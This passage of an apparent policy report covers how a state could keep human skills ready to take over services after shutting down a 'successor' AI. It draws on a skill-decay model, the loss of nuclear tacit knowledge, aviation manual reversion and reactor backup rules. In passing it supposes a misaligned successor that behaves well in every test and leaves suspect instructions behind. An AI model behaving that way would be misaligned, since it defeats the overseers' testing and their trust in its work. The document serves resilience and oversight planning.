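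Over a long handover, experts retiring without replacements is a bigger problem than experts forgetting their skills. Suppose a profession's members are spread evenly between the ages of 25 and 65, and nobody new learns the job. After ten years, a quarter of them will have passed 65. After twenty years half will have, and after forty years all of them. If employers are already hiring fewer juniors, this process starts before the handover. A state could have plenty of rusty experts to call back in the first decade but very few in the third.

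The tutor result suggests that people can learn with an AI if they still have to do the thinking. A successor could be an excellent teacher of the skills needed to replace it, but if it were shut down for misalignment, its lessons and any instructions it left behind would be suspect.

### A model of skill and delegation

To say anything about decades, someone has to build a model. *The enrichment paradox*, by Jeongju Park, Musu Kim and Sekyung Han, contains the most explicit one. It follows two quantities between 0 and 1: *H* is human skill, and *D* is the share of work that people delegate to AI. Skill changes according to

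d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*.

The first part represents learning. It is proportional to 1 − *D*, because people learn only from work they do themselves, and it slows as *H* approaches 1 because there is less left to learn. It also depends on existing skill, since people build new skill on old. The constant *α* is the speed of learning. The small number *ε* represents the ability to start again from nothing, through teachers, training programmes and documents. Without it, a skill that reached zero would stay at zero.

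The second part is forgetting, which happens at a rate *β* and only to the extent that people delegate. If they delegate everything (*D* = 1), learning stops and skill falls by the same fraction each year.

The delegation equation is

d*D*/d*t* = *γ*(*K* − *H*)(1 − *D*)*D* + *δD*(1 − *D*)*D̄*,

where *K* is the AI's ability, with 1 equal to full human competence, and *D̄* is the average delegation in the population. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are (*K* greater than *H*) and when others around them delegate. The constants *γ* and *δ* set the strength of the two effects.

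In simulations with 100 people, skill collapses quite suddenly as the AI's capability (*K*) rises. Average skill stays above 0.80 while *K* is below 0.80, then falls to 0.594 at *K* = 0.85, 0.162 at 0.90 and 0.045 at 0.95. Park, Kim and Han put the threshold near 0.85, though it moves between about 0.82 and 0.92 when they vary the other settings. They call it a hypothesis derived from the model, because existing data support their estimates of how fast people forget but do not show that a threshold exists.

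A shared successor's ability would be above 1 in nearly everything, so the exact threshold hardly matters. Since *H* cannot exceed 1, neither term in the delegation equation can then be negative, so delegation rises until people do nothing themselves. Only a rule from outside the model, such as a requirement to do some work without AI, can stop this rise.

Park, Kim and Han tested rules of this kind with *K* at 0.9. The simulated people started with a skill of about 0.8.

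| Share of work that people must do without AI | Final skill |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

The paper recommends the 20% rule, one day a week without AI, because it preserves 92% more skill than having no rule. That figure is correct, but people with no rule keep very little skill, and those who follow the rule still end up with less than 40% of what they started with. This is well below 0.5, which the paper treats as the threshold for resilience. To stay above that threshold, people need to work without AI for two days in five.

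Even 40% might not be enough with a successor that could do everything, because the simulations assume that AI can do only about 70% of tasks. Setting the skill equation to zero gives the share of work that people would have to do themselves to hold skill steady. With the paper's standard values (*α* = 0.05, *β* = 0.03, *ε* = 0.01), that share is about 54% for a skill level of 0.5 and about 75% for a level of 0.8, so a state that maintained either level would hand over less than half of the work.

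These figures apply to the whole population at once, whereas a reserve includes only a small part of it. To run a power grid, a state needs a few hundred fully competent people rather than a whole population that is half competent. It can keep those people competent by giving them real work and leaving everyone else alone. In the equation, *D* is close to 0 for the reserve and close to 1 for everyone else. The simulations show a mild version of this effect. They give a smaller loss of skill than the equations alone because some simulated individuals delegate little and stay good at the job.

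### How fast is forgetting?

The model's result depends heavily on *β*, and the evidence for its value is weak. Park, Kim and Han estimated *β* for several skills, each from one observed decline, assuming that skill decays at a constant rate. Extending those rates to ten years of full delegation gives results that vary widely between skills.

| Skill | Estimated *β* | Time to lose half | Left after ten years |
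|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' awareness of their situation | 0.002 a month | 29 years | 79% |
| Memory for places, in people who use satellite navigation | 0.01 a month | 6 years | 30% |
| Finding adenomas | 0.02 a week | 8 months | Almost nothing |

At the first rate, a country could leave a job to the successor for a decade and still have most of the skill, but at the last rate it would lose half in less than a year.

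None of the three rates deserves much confidence. The pilots' rate assumes that 38% of them had lost an ability they all once had. That figure seems to come from the 6 pilots in 16 who flew the wrong heading in the experiment by Casner and colleagues, although the paper cites a different article for it. Nobody had tested those pilots earlier in their careers. Another task from the same experiment would have implied a rate about seven times slower, because only 1 of the 16 had trouble finding the radio beacon. The estimate for memory rests on a correlation between memory and use of satellite navigation, which does not show how much anyone lost. The rate for adenomas comes from the Polish clinics, and it should be close to zero if the Norwegian trial is right.

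The researchers also fitted the model to school mathematics scores in 15 countries from 2003 to 2022, using the spread of the internet as a stand-in for delegation. The model fits well with only three adjustable numbers, and scores fell more steeply in countries where more people were online. But much else affected schools over those years, including a pandemic, and the researchers accept that such data cannot show what caused the decline.

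The model's constant rate of decay is doubtful. Pilots' hand-flying seems to get slightly rusty and then stop declining, whereas in the model any skill that people fully delegate eventually falls to zero. The model may therefore overestimate the loss of skills that people once learned very thoroughly, and be about right for the kind of knowledge that Lubold and colleagues saw fading within two years.

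### Would recovery take centuries?

*The enrichment paradox* claims that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover, but this follows from the equation only if people learn extremely slowly. If the claim were right, a reserve would be almost the only way to prevent a permanent shutdown from leading to a permanent loss of competence.

After a shutdown there is nothing to delegate to, so *D* is 0 and the forgetting term disappears. This leaves

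d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*).

Separating the variables and integrating from *H* = 0 to *H* = 0.5 gives the time needed to get from no skill to half of full skill:

*t* = ln[(0.5 + *ε*)/(0.5*ε*)] / [*α*(1 + *ε*)].

The paper uses an *ε* of 0.01 for an institution that has lost nearly everything, which gives a recovery time of about 4.6/*α*. For individuals who still remember something, it uses 0.25, which gives about 1.4/*α*. If *α* is 0.5 a year, a value chosen only for illustration, the institution takes about nine years to recover and the individuals take about three.

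The paper gives three inconsistent answers for how long recovery takes. The first is 28 to 78 time units, depending on *ε*, and the formula roughly agrees, giving 29 and 92 with the paper's standard *α* of 0.05. The second is 2,000 units, which is how long full recovery would take if skill kept growing at its slow initial rate, but growth speeds up as people acquire skill to build on. The third is "centuries", but the paper never says how long a time unit is. Seventy-eight units would be six and a half years if the unit is a month, or a lifetime if it is a year.

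The formula can give centuries if *α* is small enough. The school data gave an *α* of 0.013, and if that is a yearly rate, the result is about 350 years. But that rate cannot be how fast people learn. By the same formula, a child who knew no mathematics would need more than a century to become half competent, even with *ε* at 0.25, and schools manage it in about ten years. The fitted number describes how national averages drift when schooling is already in place, not how fast a beginner with a teacher improves.

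The formula also shows how much a small surviving core of skill shortens rebuilding. The next table gives the years needed to reach half of full skill, again with *α* at 0.5 a year.

| Skill at the time of shutdown | Few teachers or records (*ε* = 0.01) | Good teachers and records (*ε* = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2 years | 2.9 years |
| 0.1 | 4.2 years | 2.2 years |
| 0.2 | 2.7 years | 1.6 years |

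Keeping a tenth of the original skill cuts the time needed to rebuild it by more than half if there is little else to learn from. Good teachers and records cut it even more. Having both the remaining skill and these resources is better still, but each saves less time when the other is present because they partly substitute for each other. A few people who can still do the work and teach it, along with documents that explain it, are therefore both the cheapest and the most valuable part of a reserve.

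The years in this table depend on a guess about *α*, which would vary from job to job, since nuclear engineers take longer to train than payroll clerks. The ratios between the cells do not depend on *α*, so they are more reliable. Even the shortest time in the table is more than a year, which is far too long to leave a water supply or a hospital without trained staff. Whatever a country needs in the first weeks has to be ready before the shutdown, and retraining can help only with later needs.

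### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Teachers and documents, which *ε* has so far covered together, are not interchangeable for many skills, because part of the skill is tacit knowledge. This knowledge passes from one person to another through practice. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) defines it as "practical, often undocumented understanding acquired through participation". An experienced engineer may know that a certain pump sounds different a week before it fails, and may never have thought of this as information.

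Rohde argues that organisations can lose such knowledge without noticing. AI keeps producing work that looks right, so managers conclude that it has replaced people's ability as well as their output. They hire fewer people, and apprenticeship and informal review decline. Nobody finds out what is missing until something breaks in an unfamiliar way. The essay relies mainly on evidence from software and does not measure the loss, but its account is plausible for a handover because the successor's work would look right nearly all the time.

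*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the classic study of tacit knowledge in a whole field, questions the common belief that humanity can never forget how to make the bomb. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers, who relied heavily on judgement. Computer simulations of nuclear explosions are approximate, and a designer has to know when to distrust them. Designers learned this from older colleagues and from seeing how real tests differed from their predictions. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designing and testing stopped for long enough, this judgement would die with the people who had it. A later generation could still build a bomb but would have to reinvent much of the craft.

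They supported the argument with the history of other countries' programmes. The Manhattan Project took about three years to produce a bomb, when nobody yet knew whether one would work. The Soviet Union took four years after the war, although its spies had obtained a detailed description of the American design. Britain took more than five, although British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. If the written design were all that mattered, the countries that followed should have been much faster.

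This comparison is suggestive but imperfect, because much of the time went into producing plutonium and enriched uranium, which takes years even with perfect instructions, and neither follower had as much money as the United States. The history is stronger evidence that documents are not enough than of how much time tacit knowledge saves. It also shows that people can reinvent lost or secret know-how within a few years if a government wants it badly enough.

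A later American case shows more clearly how know-how disappears. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material used in several warheads, including the W76, which American submarines carry. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it until 1989. In 2000, the government decided to refurbish the W76 and found that it needed more Fogbank. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the nuclear weapons agency had kept few records of the process, and that almost all the staff who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left. The agency spent $69 million on the problem, and the first refurbished warhead was a year late.

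Better records and a few experienced workers would have helped engineers remake Fogbank, but they would not have been enough. According to the Los Alamos laboratory's account, *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (2009), engineers reconstructed the old process and still could not make the material correctly. They eventually found that the modern method of purifying one ingredient removed an impurity that the material needed to work properly. The old supply had contained this impurity, but the original workers never knew it mattered, so they could not have written it down or taught it to anyone.

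Keeping experts and manuals preserves the knowledge people are aware of having. The only protection against a problem like the missing impurity is to keep doing the work, so that if a new supplier or cleaning method causes a fault, the next batch fails while people who made the last good one are still around. The United States could spend years finding the fault in Fogbank because the old warheads were still on the submarines, but a city would have only a few days to find a similar fault in its water plant after a shutdown.

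## How does aviation keep pilots able to fly by hand?

Manual reversion is a return to human or mechanical control when automation fails or someone switches it off. Aviation prepares for it by building backup controls into aircraft and making pilots practise. The backup controls are very good, but the practice is less consistent. Regulators require a short list of hand-flown simulator exercises but only advise airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights. Three years after first giving that advice, the US regulator did not know whether airlines had followed it.

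### When a Boeing 737 loses its hydraulics

Pilots steer a 737 with ailerons to roll the aircraft, elevators to raise and lower its nose, and a rudder to swing the nose left and right. Hydraulic units supply most of the force that moves these surfaces. According to Boeing's *737 Flight Crew Operations Manual* (2007), either of the two main hydraulic systems, A and B, can move them all by itself. If B fails, an electric motor can still lower the main flaps, which let the aircraft fly slowly enough to land.

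If both systems fail, the pilots move the ailerons and elevators with their own strength. The controls are heavier because of friction and the pressure of the air. A standby hydraulic system still moves the rudder. The pilots balance the aircraft by changing the angle of the tailplane, with an electric motor or by turning a wheel that pulls on cables.

Flying this way is hard. In a discussion of the technique on a pilots' forum (TopBunk and B73567AMT, 2004), one poster quoted a flight manual's instruction to bank no more than 20 degrees, and the other warned that in the older 737-200 one person cannot turn and rebalance the aircraft at the same time.

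A crew had to fly by hand in June 1985, on a flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, a warning light showed that hydraulic system B was low on fluid. As the captain switched B to power only the rudder, system A failed. Another fault then prevented the crew from lowering the flaps. They landed safely, and none of the 96 people on board was hurt.

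### How an Airbus steps down

On most modern Airbus aircraft, the pilot's sidestick sends electronic signals to computers, which calculate how far to move the control surfaces. The computers follow a set of rules called a control law, and if parts of the system fail, they switch to a simpler one. *Flight Control Laws*, an entry in the aviation safety reference SKYbrary, describes the steps from one law to the next, using the A330 as its main example.

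| Control law | Example of a cause | What the computers still do |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | No serious fault | Limit pitch, bank, speed and stress on the aircraft, and prevent a stall |
| Alternate 1 | One faulty air-data unit | Limit bank and stress, but only warn of a stall |
| Alternate 2 | Two faulty air-data units | Limit stress, but not bank |
| Direct | Failure of all three primary flight computers | Pass on the pilot's commands without any limits |
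| Mechanical backup | Temporary loss of all electrical power | Nothing |

In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. Under normal law, the computers prevent a stall even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. Direct law removes this protection, the autopilot is unavailable, and the pilot has to adjust the tailplane by hand. The aircraft can fly in this mode with only one of its five flight computers working.

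A state could copy this arrangement by having its tax or power systems fall back first on simple programs with fixed rules, then on paper if those failed. People would still need to know which mode the system was in and what it had stopped doing for them.

The Airbus mechanical backup is much more limited than the 737's. Pilots can use the rudder pedals and the tailplane to hold the aircraft level while they restart the computers, but the designers did not intend the backup for finishing the flight. The cables on a Boeing 777 serve a similar purpose. A backup like this would suit a successor AI that had crashed and needed an hour to restart. After a shutdown for misalignment, there might be nothing safe to restart, so a state would need something closer to the 737's controls, which pilots can use to land.

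The 777 also has a switch that disconnects all three primary flight computers. The pilots' commands then go straight to the electronics that move the control surfaces, and the pilots can still fly and land the aircraft. Using the switch is closer to a deliberate shutdown than any of the failures in the table, because pilots can disconnect the computers even when they still appear to work.

Relying on computers can also change how engineers design aircraft. SKYbrary notes that because flight computers prevent excessive stress, designers can make some components lighter. If a successor designed a power grid with narrow safety margins that it could manage second by second, human operators might not be able to run the grid safely, no matter how well they had trained.

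### Air France 447

When an autopilot disconnects, the crew can have working controls but not understand what is happening. On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to alternate law, a mode with fewer automatic protections. According to the French investigators' 2012 final report, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled.

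The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The airspeed readings were wrong for only about a minute, and the controls still responded, but the crew never recognised the stall. They kept the nose too high for most of the descent, and the aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The two co-pilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed.

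The crash fits the simulator experiments in which pilots could handle the aircraft but lost track of what it was doing. It also shows a problem with stepping down through control laws. When the aircraft left normal law, the computers stopped limiting how steeply the pilot could raise the nose, so the crew lost stall protection just as they began to need it.

People can also misread automation that is working. In July 2013, the crew of Asiana Airlines flight 214 let their speed fall too low and crashed short of the runway in San Francisco. Investigators found that the crew had not properly understood the aircraft's automated systems, according to *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG). The OIG audits the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines.

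An official taking over from the successor AI could face a similar problem to these crews. A grid operator might have working switches and a manual but not know which readings on the screen were wrong. Drills would need to include misleading information as well as missing automation.

### What pilots have to do

Two fatal crashes in 2009, including Air France 447, led several regulators to look again at manual flying, according to the Department of Transportation OIG's *FAA Has Opportunities To Better Inform International Pilot Training for Boeing Aircraft* (2022). The FAA issued a new training rule in 2013 and gave airlines until 2019 to comply, so the lessons of the crashes took ten years to become compulsory training in the United States.

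Aviation now relies mainly on three binding rules to keep pilots able to fly by hand. *Pilot qualification*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires recent experience. The Code's *Pilots* section contains the training rule that followed the 2009 crashes, and the FAA's *Proficiency checks* sets the testing schedule.

| What the rules require | How often |
|---|---|
| Three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft, or in a simulator | Every 90 days |
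| Hand-flown slow flight, departure and arrival, and flight with unreliable airspeed, plus recovery from stalls and loss of control, all in a simulator | Every 24 months |
| Recovery from a bounced landing, in a simulator | Every 36 months |
| For captains, a proficiency check | Every 12 months, with a second check or simulator course every 6 months |
| For other pilots, a proficiency check or a simulated airline flight | Every 24 months, with a check or simulator course every 12 months |

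A pilot who misses the 90-day requirement cannot fly passengers until an examiner has watched them make three more take-offs and landings. These must include an engine failure on take-off and an instrument landing in the worst visibility in which the airline is allowed to land. The pilot can do all of this in a simulator, which FLYING's *Comparing Currency* describes as routine. A non-AI reserve could likewise suspend someone's authority to do the job if they have not practised recently, and restore it once they pass a short, demanding test.

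None of these rules specifies how much of an ordinary flight a pilot must fly by hand, but the FAA has issued advice on it. *Manual Flight Operations* (January 2013) warned that manual handling errors were increasing and encouraged airlines to let pilots practise hand-flying during quiet periods. *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) suggested that pilots sometimes hand-fly the whole departure and arrival, and possibly the entire flight.

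The fullest guidance is the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), a non-binding advisory circular. It recommends surprise exercises, because pilots repeat the standard ones so often that their scores may not show how well they would cope with anything else. In one example, pilots fly a visual approach by hand from 20 miles out, without automatic thrust or guidance from controllers.

The FAA advises airlines against quotas such as ten hours of manual flying a month unless they have scientific evidence for the number. That is reasonable, and it applies equally to the proposal in *The enrichment paradox* that people work without AI one day a week. But without a minimum, an airline can follow the advice without changing much.

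European regulators are more cautious. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), encourages airlines to emphasise manual flying in training and, "when feasible", on ordinary flights. The bulletin is also only advice, and EASA decided that the problem did not justify a binding safety directive. European airlines' policies range from requiring full automation except at take-off and landing to encouraging pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain height.

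FlightGlobal attributes the European caution to flight data, which show more unstable and abandoned approaches when airlines allow this practice. American regulators accept some of that risk in good conditions because they think pilots need the experience. A government would face the same choice over whether its tax office or hospitals should do real work without the successor. Staff learn more from real work than from an exercise, but their mistakes would harm members of the public.

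### Whether pilots get the practice

A January 2016 audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that the FAA still had not determined whether airlines had increased manual flying after its 2013 alert. FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation for 90% of flight time, but nobody had industry-wide data to check the figure. Only two of the nine airlines the auditors visited had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two of the nine discouraged manual flying in normal conditions, and one of those allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, where its managers said its pilots rarely if ever flew.

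Simulator training did not make up for this. None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how much time pilots should spend flying by hand. The binding rules on take-offs, landings and emergencies allowed some automation, and one examiner told the auditors that most pilots taking a test "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to avoid mistakes. A test can therefore fail to measure a skill if people are allowed to use the machine instead.

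Auditors at the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General were also concerned about monitoring, which means checking what the aircraft and the other pilot are doing. Only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans they reviewed specifically mentioned it. In a 1994 NTSB study, monitoring errors played a part in 31 of 37 airline accidents. The auditors asked the FAA to write standards for judging whether pilots got enough manual practice. The FAA agreed and pointed to its new training rule, but the auditors left the recommendation unresolved because the FAA had not explained how it knew the rule would be enough.

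The 2022 audit looked mainly at other countries and did not determine whether American pilots were flying by hand more often. The auditors surveyed 50 aviation authorities, and 29 replied. Twenty-six required some manual flying exercises, but only 15 encouraged practice on ordinary flights, including 4 of the 11 from Europe and the North Atlantic. Twenty-two required airlines to have a policy on using automation. The FAA said it also required one, but the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found no such requirement.

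More recent figures suggest that manual flying is still rare. *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), by RASG-PA, a regional safety group for the Americas, cites data from three large airlines whose pilots flew by hand for less than five minutes per flight on average. These airlines may not be typical.

The pilots Casner and colleagues tested still flew well by hand, so a reserve might be able to maintain physical, well-drilled skills with very little practice, though judgement would probably need more.

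An international working group also found that many pilots depend too much on automation and lack basic hand-flying skills (Massy-Beresford and Broderick, *ICAO Study*). In Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), the training consultant Sunjoo Advani describes asking a senior examiner to fly straight and level in direct law, which even the examiner found difficult. When Advani's firm surveyed just over 20 airlines, 30% admitted that they knew little about their pilots' manual skills.

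Airlines may unintentionally discourage pilots from practising flying by hand. They record flight data to spot dangerous flying, and comments in the survey of training managers and chief pilots described pilots as reluctant to fly by hand because they feared that deviations in the data would make them look bad. RASG-PA recommends that airlines accept more variation during practice and reassure pilots that they will not be punished. A successor that constantly measured officials' work would discourage practice much more strongly, since almost anything an official did unaided would look like a drop in quality.

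Teaching the manual skill first may help. In 2014, Airbus announced a training plan for its new A350 in which pilots spend their first simulator session flying by hand, before they learn to use the automation. A state could train the staff of its reserve in the same order while it still has people who can teach them.

### Grounding the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how aviation copes when regulators withdraw a whole class of aircraft at once. A Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft had a new automated system, MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the tailplane. At the time of the first crash, pilots reportedly did not know MCAS existed.

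As a manual backup, pilots could cut power to the tailplane's motor and move the tailplane by turning a wheel by hand. Ethiopia's investigators reported that the crew of the second aircraft tried this but could not make it work. The aircraft was flying very fast, and air pressure on the tail had probably made the wheel too hard to turn. The crew then restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Boeing's manual for the earlier 737 warns that the wheel can take more effort to turn in some conditions. A backup tested only in easy conditions may fail in the emergency it is meant for.

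Regulators disagreed at first about grounding the MAX. China grounded its fleet on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, and many other countries followed. The FAA saw no basis for a grounding until 13 March, when it ordered one after new evidence linked the two accidents. Each country could act in its own airspace without waiting for the others, which made the dispute much less dangerous than one over a successor AI running in several countries at once.

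Boeing then had to fix MCAS, which had relied on a single sensor and could activate repeatedly. Engineers rewrote it to compare two sensors and limited how often and how strongly it could act. FAA pilots tested the aircraft in the summer of 2020, and in September regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and Europe evaluated the new training together.

In November 2020, 20 months after the grounding, the FAA allowed the MAX to return to service once airlines had installed the new software, changed some wiring, made a test flight with each aircraft and trained their pilots in a simulator. Europe's regulator approved the aircraft in January 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

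Returning the successor to service after a shutdown could follow the same steps, with each state testing the repair for itself. AI law offers little guidance so far. Perez reviewed forty AI governance instruments and found that only seven had binding requirements for stopping a system, and that none fully specified when the system could restart. Testing would be harder than it was for the MAX, because investigators could trace both MAX crashes to one software function, while a misaligned successor might behave well in every test.

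The states would also have to agree on how skilled their reserve staff should be. In 2022, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General pointed out that the FAA publishes training recommendations for each aircraft without stating how experienced it assumes the pilots will be. American first officers need at least 750 hours of flying, while 18 of the 29 authorities surveyed accepted a licence that requires only 240 hours. A procedure that worked well for one state's staff might be too difficult for another's.

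Airlines coped with the grounding mainly because other aircraft could carry the passengers. They had fewer than 400 MAX aircraft in service, under 2% of the world's airliners. Southwest, the largest American operator, had 34 in a fleet of about 750. Airlines cancelled flights, kept older aircraft for longer and leased others. The pandemic then removed most of the demand for air travel in spring 2020, which made the last eight months of the grounding much easier to manage.

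Those other aircraft were already in daily use, with mechanics, spare parts and airport slots. MAX pilots could also fly the previous generation of 737 because regulators treated the two as the same type, so many went back to it without retraining. A state that had handed nearly everything to one successor would have no working alternative to switch to. If it kept some hospitals, power stations and tax offices running without the successor, it could expand those, though going from 2% of a service to all of it is far harder than replacing a missing 2%.

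American aviation stopped almost completely on 11 September 2001, when the FAA ordered every civilian aircraft in US airspace to land. Airline flights began to return two days later, with tighter security but the same aircraft and crews, because nothing was wrong with either.

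## How do nuclear plants keep control without their automation?

Unlike an aircraft in flight, a nuclear reactor can shut down at any time. Engineers design plants so that many faults in the automation shut down the reactor, and operators can also do so from inside or outside the control room. Cooling the reactor afterwards is harder because the fuel keeps producing heat. At both Three Mile Island and Fukushima, the reactors shut down automatically, but their cores later melted because they lost cooling.

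### Stopping a reactor and cooling it

A reactor produces heat by splitting uranium atoms, which release neutrons that split more atoms. Control rods end this chain reaction by absorbing the neutrons. In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, electromagnets hold the rods above the core, and cutting the current drops them into it within a few seconds. This emergency stop, called a trip, needs no power or software, and a power cut can trigger it.

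After a reactor trips, or shuts down suddenly, radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat. A reactor that was producing 3,000 megawatts of heat still produces roughly 195 just after the trip, 45 after an hour and 12 after a day. Twelve megawatts can boil away about 19 tonnes of water an hour.

A stopped system is in a safe state if it does no further harm without active control. A reactor approaches this state slowly. Operators first hold the reactor in hot shutdown, with the chain reaction stopped but the water still hot and under pressure. They then bring it to cold shutdown, with the water below boiling point at normal pressure. Pumps still have to run, but people have more time to respond if one breaks down. The AP1000, a newer American design, can cool itself for 72 hours without operators or mains power.

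### Controls inside and outside the control room

In a typical plant, four separate channels measure conditions such as pressure and temperature, and the reactor shuts down automatically if any two of them show a reading outside its limits. Operators can also shut it down by hand from the control room. A compilation of engineering standards from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) includes a requirement that manual controls take as few separate actions and depend on as little equipment as possible.

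General Design Criterion 19, one of the NRC's basic rules for reactor design, requires instruments and controls outside the control room in case fire or smoke forces operators to leave it. Operators must be able to use them to bring the reactor to hot shutdown promptly and keep it there. Cold shutdown only has to be possible later, with suitable procedures. A state could plan its reserve the same way, with full preparation for the first days and a workable plan for the months after.

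A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975 showed that one accident could disable several backups. A worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to insulation. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables and knocked out one reactor's emergency cooling. The operators used pumps intended for other jobs to keep the core covered with water. The fire rules that followed, in a copy published by CustomsMobile, require plants to keep one set of hot-shutdown equipment safe from any single fire.

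### One defect in every channel

Four channels protect well against faults that occur independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each channel has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing when the plant needs it. Two working channels are enough to trip the reactor, so the system fails only if at least three fail together, which has a chance of about 4 in a billion. Now suppose that all four run the same software, and that one emergency in 10,000 triggers a hidden defect that disables them all. The system would then fail about 25,000 times as often, and a fifth identical channel would not help.

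Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) guides the agency's staff in checking whether a digital system has enough protection against one.

Such a failure might begin when the pumps that supply water to the steam generators stop. The reactor cannot get rid of its heat, so the pressure climbs. All four sensors measure the rise correctly. But the rise coincides with a change elsewhere in the plant, a combination nobody tested, and the software in every channel freezes at the last normal reading. No channel votes to trip the reactor, and any screen that relies on the same software shows normal pressure.

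Many plants have a second automatic system in case the reactor fails to shut down automatically when it should. The NRC accepts it as a backup only if the plant's owner shows that a single defect is unlikely to disable both systems. A separate timer could also put the equipment into a safe state if the software stopped responding.

If neither worked, an operator could notice the pressure on an independent display and trip the reactor by hand. The owner has to show that people can do this reliably and in time. The manual control should connect downstream of anything the defect could affect, since a button that only sent a request to the frozen software would be useless.

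A partial failure can be worse than a complete one. If the software starts only part of the emergency cooling but indicates that all of it is running, operators may take longer to correct the problem than if nothing had started. Similarly, after a shutdown, a payments system might show that it had paid everyone when it had paid only most people.

Under the current policy, which the NRC's commissioners approved in 2023, an owner must look for common-cause failures, analyse their effects, and show that the plant can prevent or limit each one, or that the risk is insignificant. An owner who can show neither must provide a different kind of backup. The control room also needs independent displays and manual controls for the most important functions, such as stopping the chain reaction and removing heat, unless the owner proposes something equally safe. The guidance is not binding, but owners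 who depart from it have to justify their alternative.

Testing can replace a backup only in very simple systems, because the owner must try every possible combination and sequence of inputs. Thirty on-off switches alone have more than a billion combinations. Nobody could test a successor AI this way, so by this standard a state could never use good test results to justify going without a backup.

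The NRC also lets ordinary control systems that run continuously serve as a backup without meeting extra quality standards, but a plant's owner has to demonstrate that a standby system will work. This is another reason for a state to build its reserve around institutions that do real work.

Regulators in different countries agree that plants need protection against common-cause failures, but they accept different ways of showing that a plant has it (Nuclear Plant Journal, 2019). Two rival states might likewise agree that each should have a reserve but disagree about whether the other's would work.

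### What operators must do to keep a licence

American reactor operators need a personal licence, and they lose the right to use it if they don't practise. The eCFR's *Part 55—Operators' Licenses*, from the online edition of US federal regulations, sets these requirements:

| Requirement | How much or how often |
|---|---|
| Work on shift in a licensed post | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter |
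| Return to work after missing that minimum | 40 hours on shift under supervision, including a full tour of the plant |
| Requalification training, with a written exam | A continuous cycle of no more than 24 months |
| Operating test | Every year |
| Practice in start-up, shutdown and major emergencies, such as losing coolant or electrical power | Every year |
| Practice with other faults, such as stuck control rods or a failed automatic control | Every two years |
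| Licence renewal | Every six years |

The practice list contains 27 tasks, 12 of them annual, although the NRC can approve a training programme based on the plant's own analysis of the job. Operators can practise on a simulator, which has to behave like their own plant. If applicants use one for their required experience in changing the reactor's power, it must also model the plant's latest fuel load. A state would find it hard to keep its drills this accurate if the successor kept redesigning the services.

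The minimum of seven 8-hour shifts a quarter comes to 56 hours, or about 11% of a full-time job. In the simulations in *The enrichment paradox*, doing a similar share of work without AI (10%) preserved little skill. But reactor operators also train and take tests, and most work many more shifts than the minimum.

The shift rule suggests a way to maintain a large reserve with relatively few real jobs. A post staffed around the clock has 273 eight-hour shifts in a quarter, enough for 39 people to work seven each. If a state reserved 100 such posts for humans, it could keep up to 3,900 people in some practice. They would be less practised than a few hundred full-time staff, so a state would probably want some of each.

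American licensing rules may soon change. The NRC's February presentation, *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026), listed a revision of Part 55 among the agency's plans. In September, the NRC proposed an overhaul that would apply to existing plants and allow more flexibility in licensing control-room staff, according to gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026).

### Three Mile Island

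Early on 28 March 1979, at the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure rose, a relief valve opened and the reactor shut down automatically, all within about eight seconds. The valve should have closed again, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped through it. The operators thought it had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

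About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began forcing about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute into the reactor. The operators saw the water rising in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the reactor's pressure. They had learned in training never to let it fill completely, so they shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. But the level was misleading, because steam was forming in the reactor and pushing water into the tank while the core lost its coolant. More than two hours passed before anyone closed a second valve to stop the leak, and about half the core melted. The containment building kept in most of the radioactive material.

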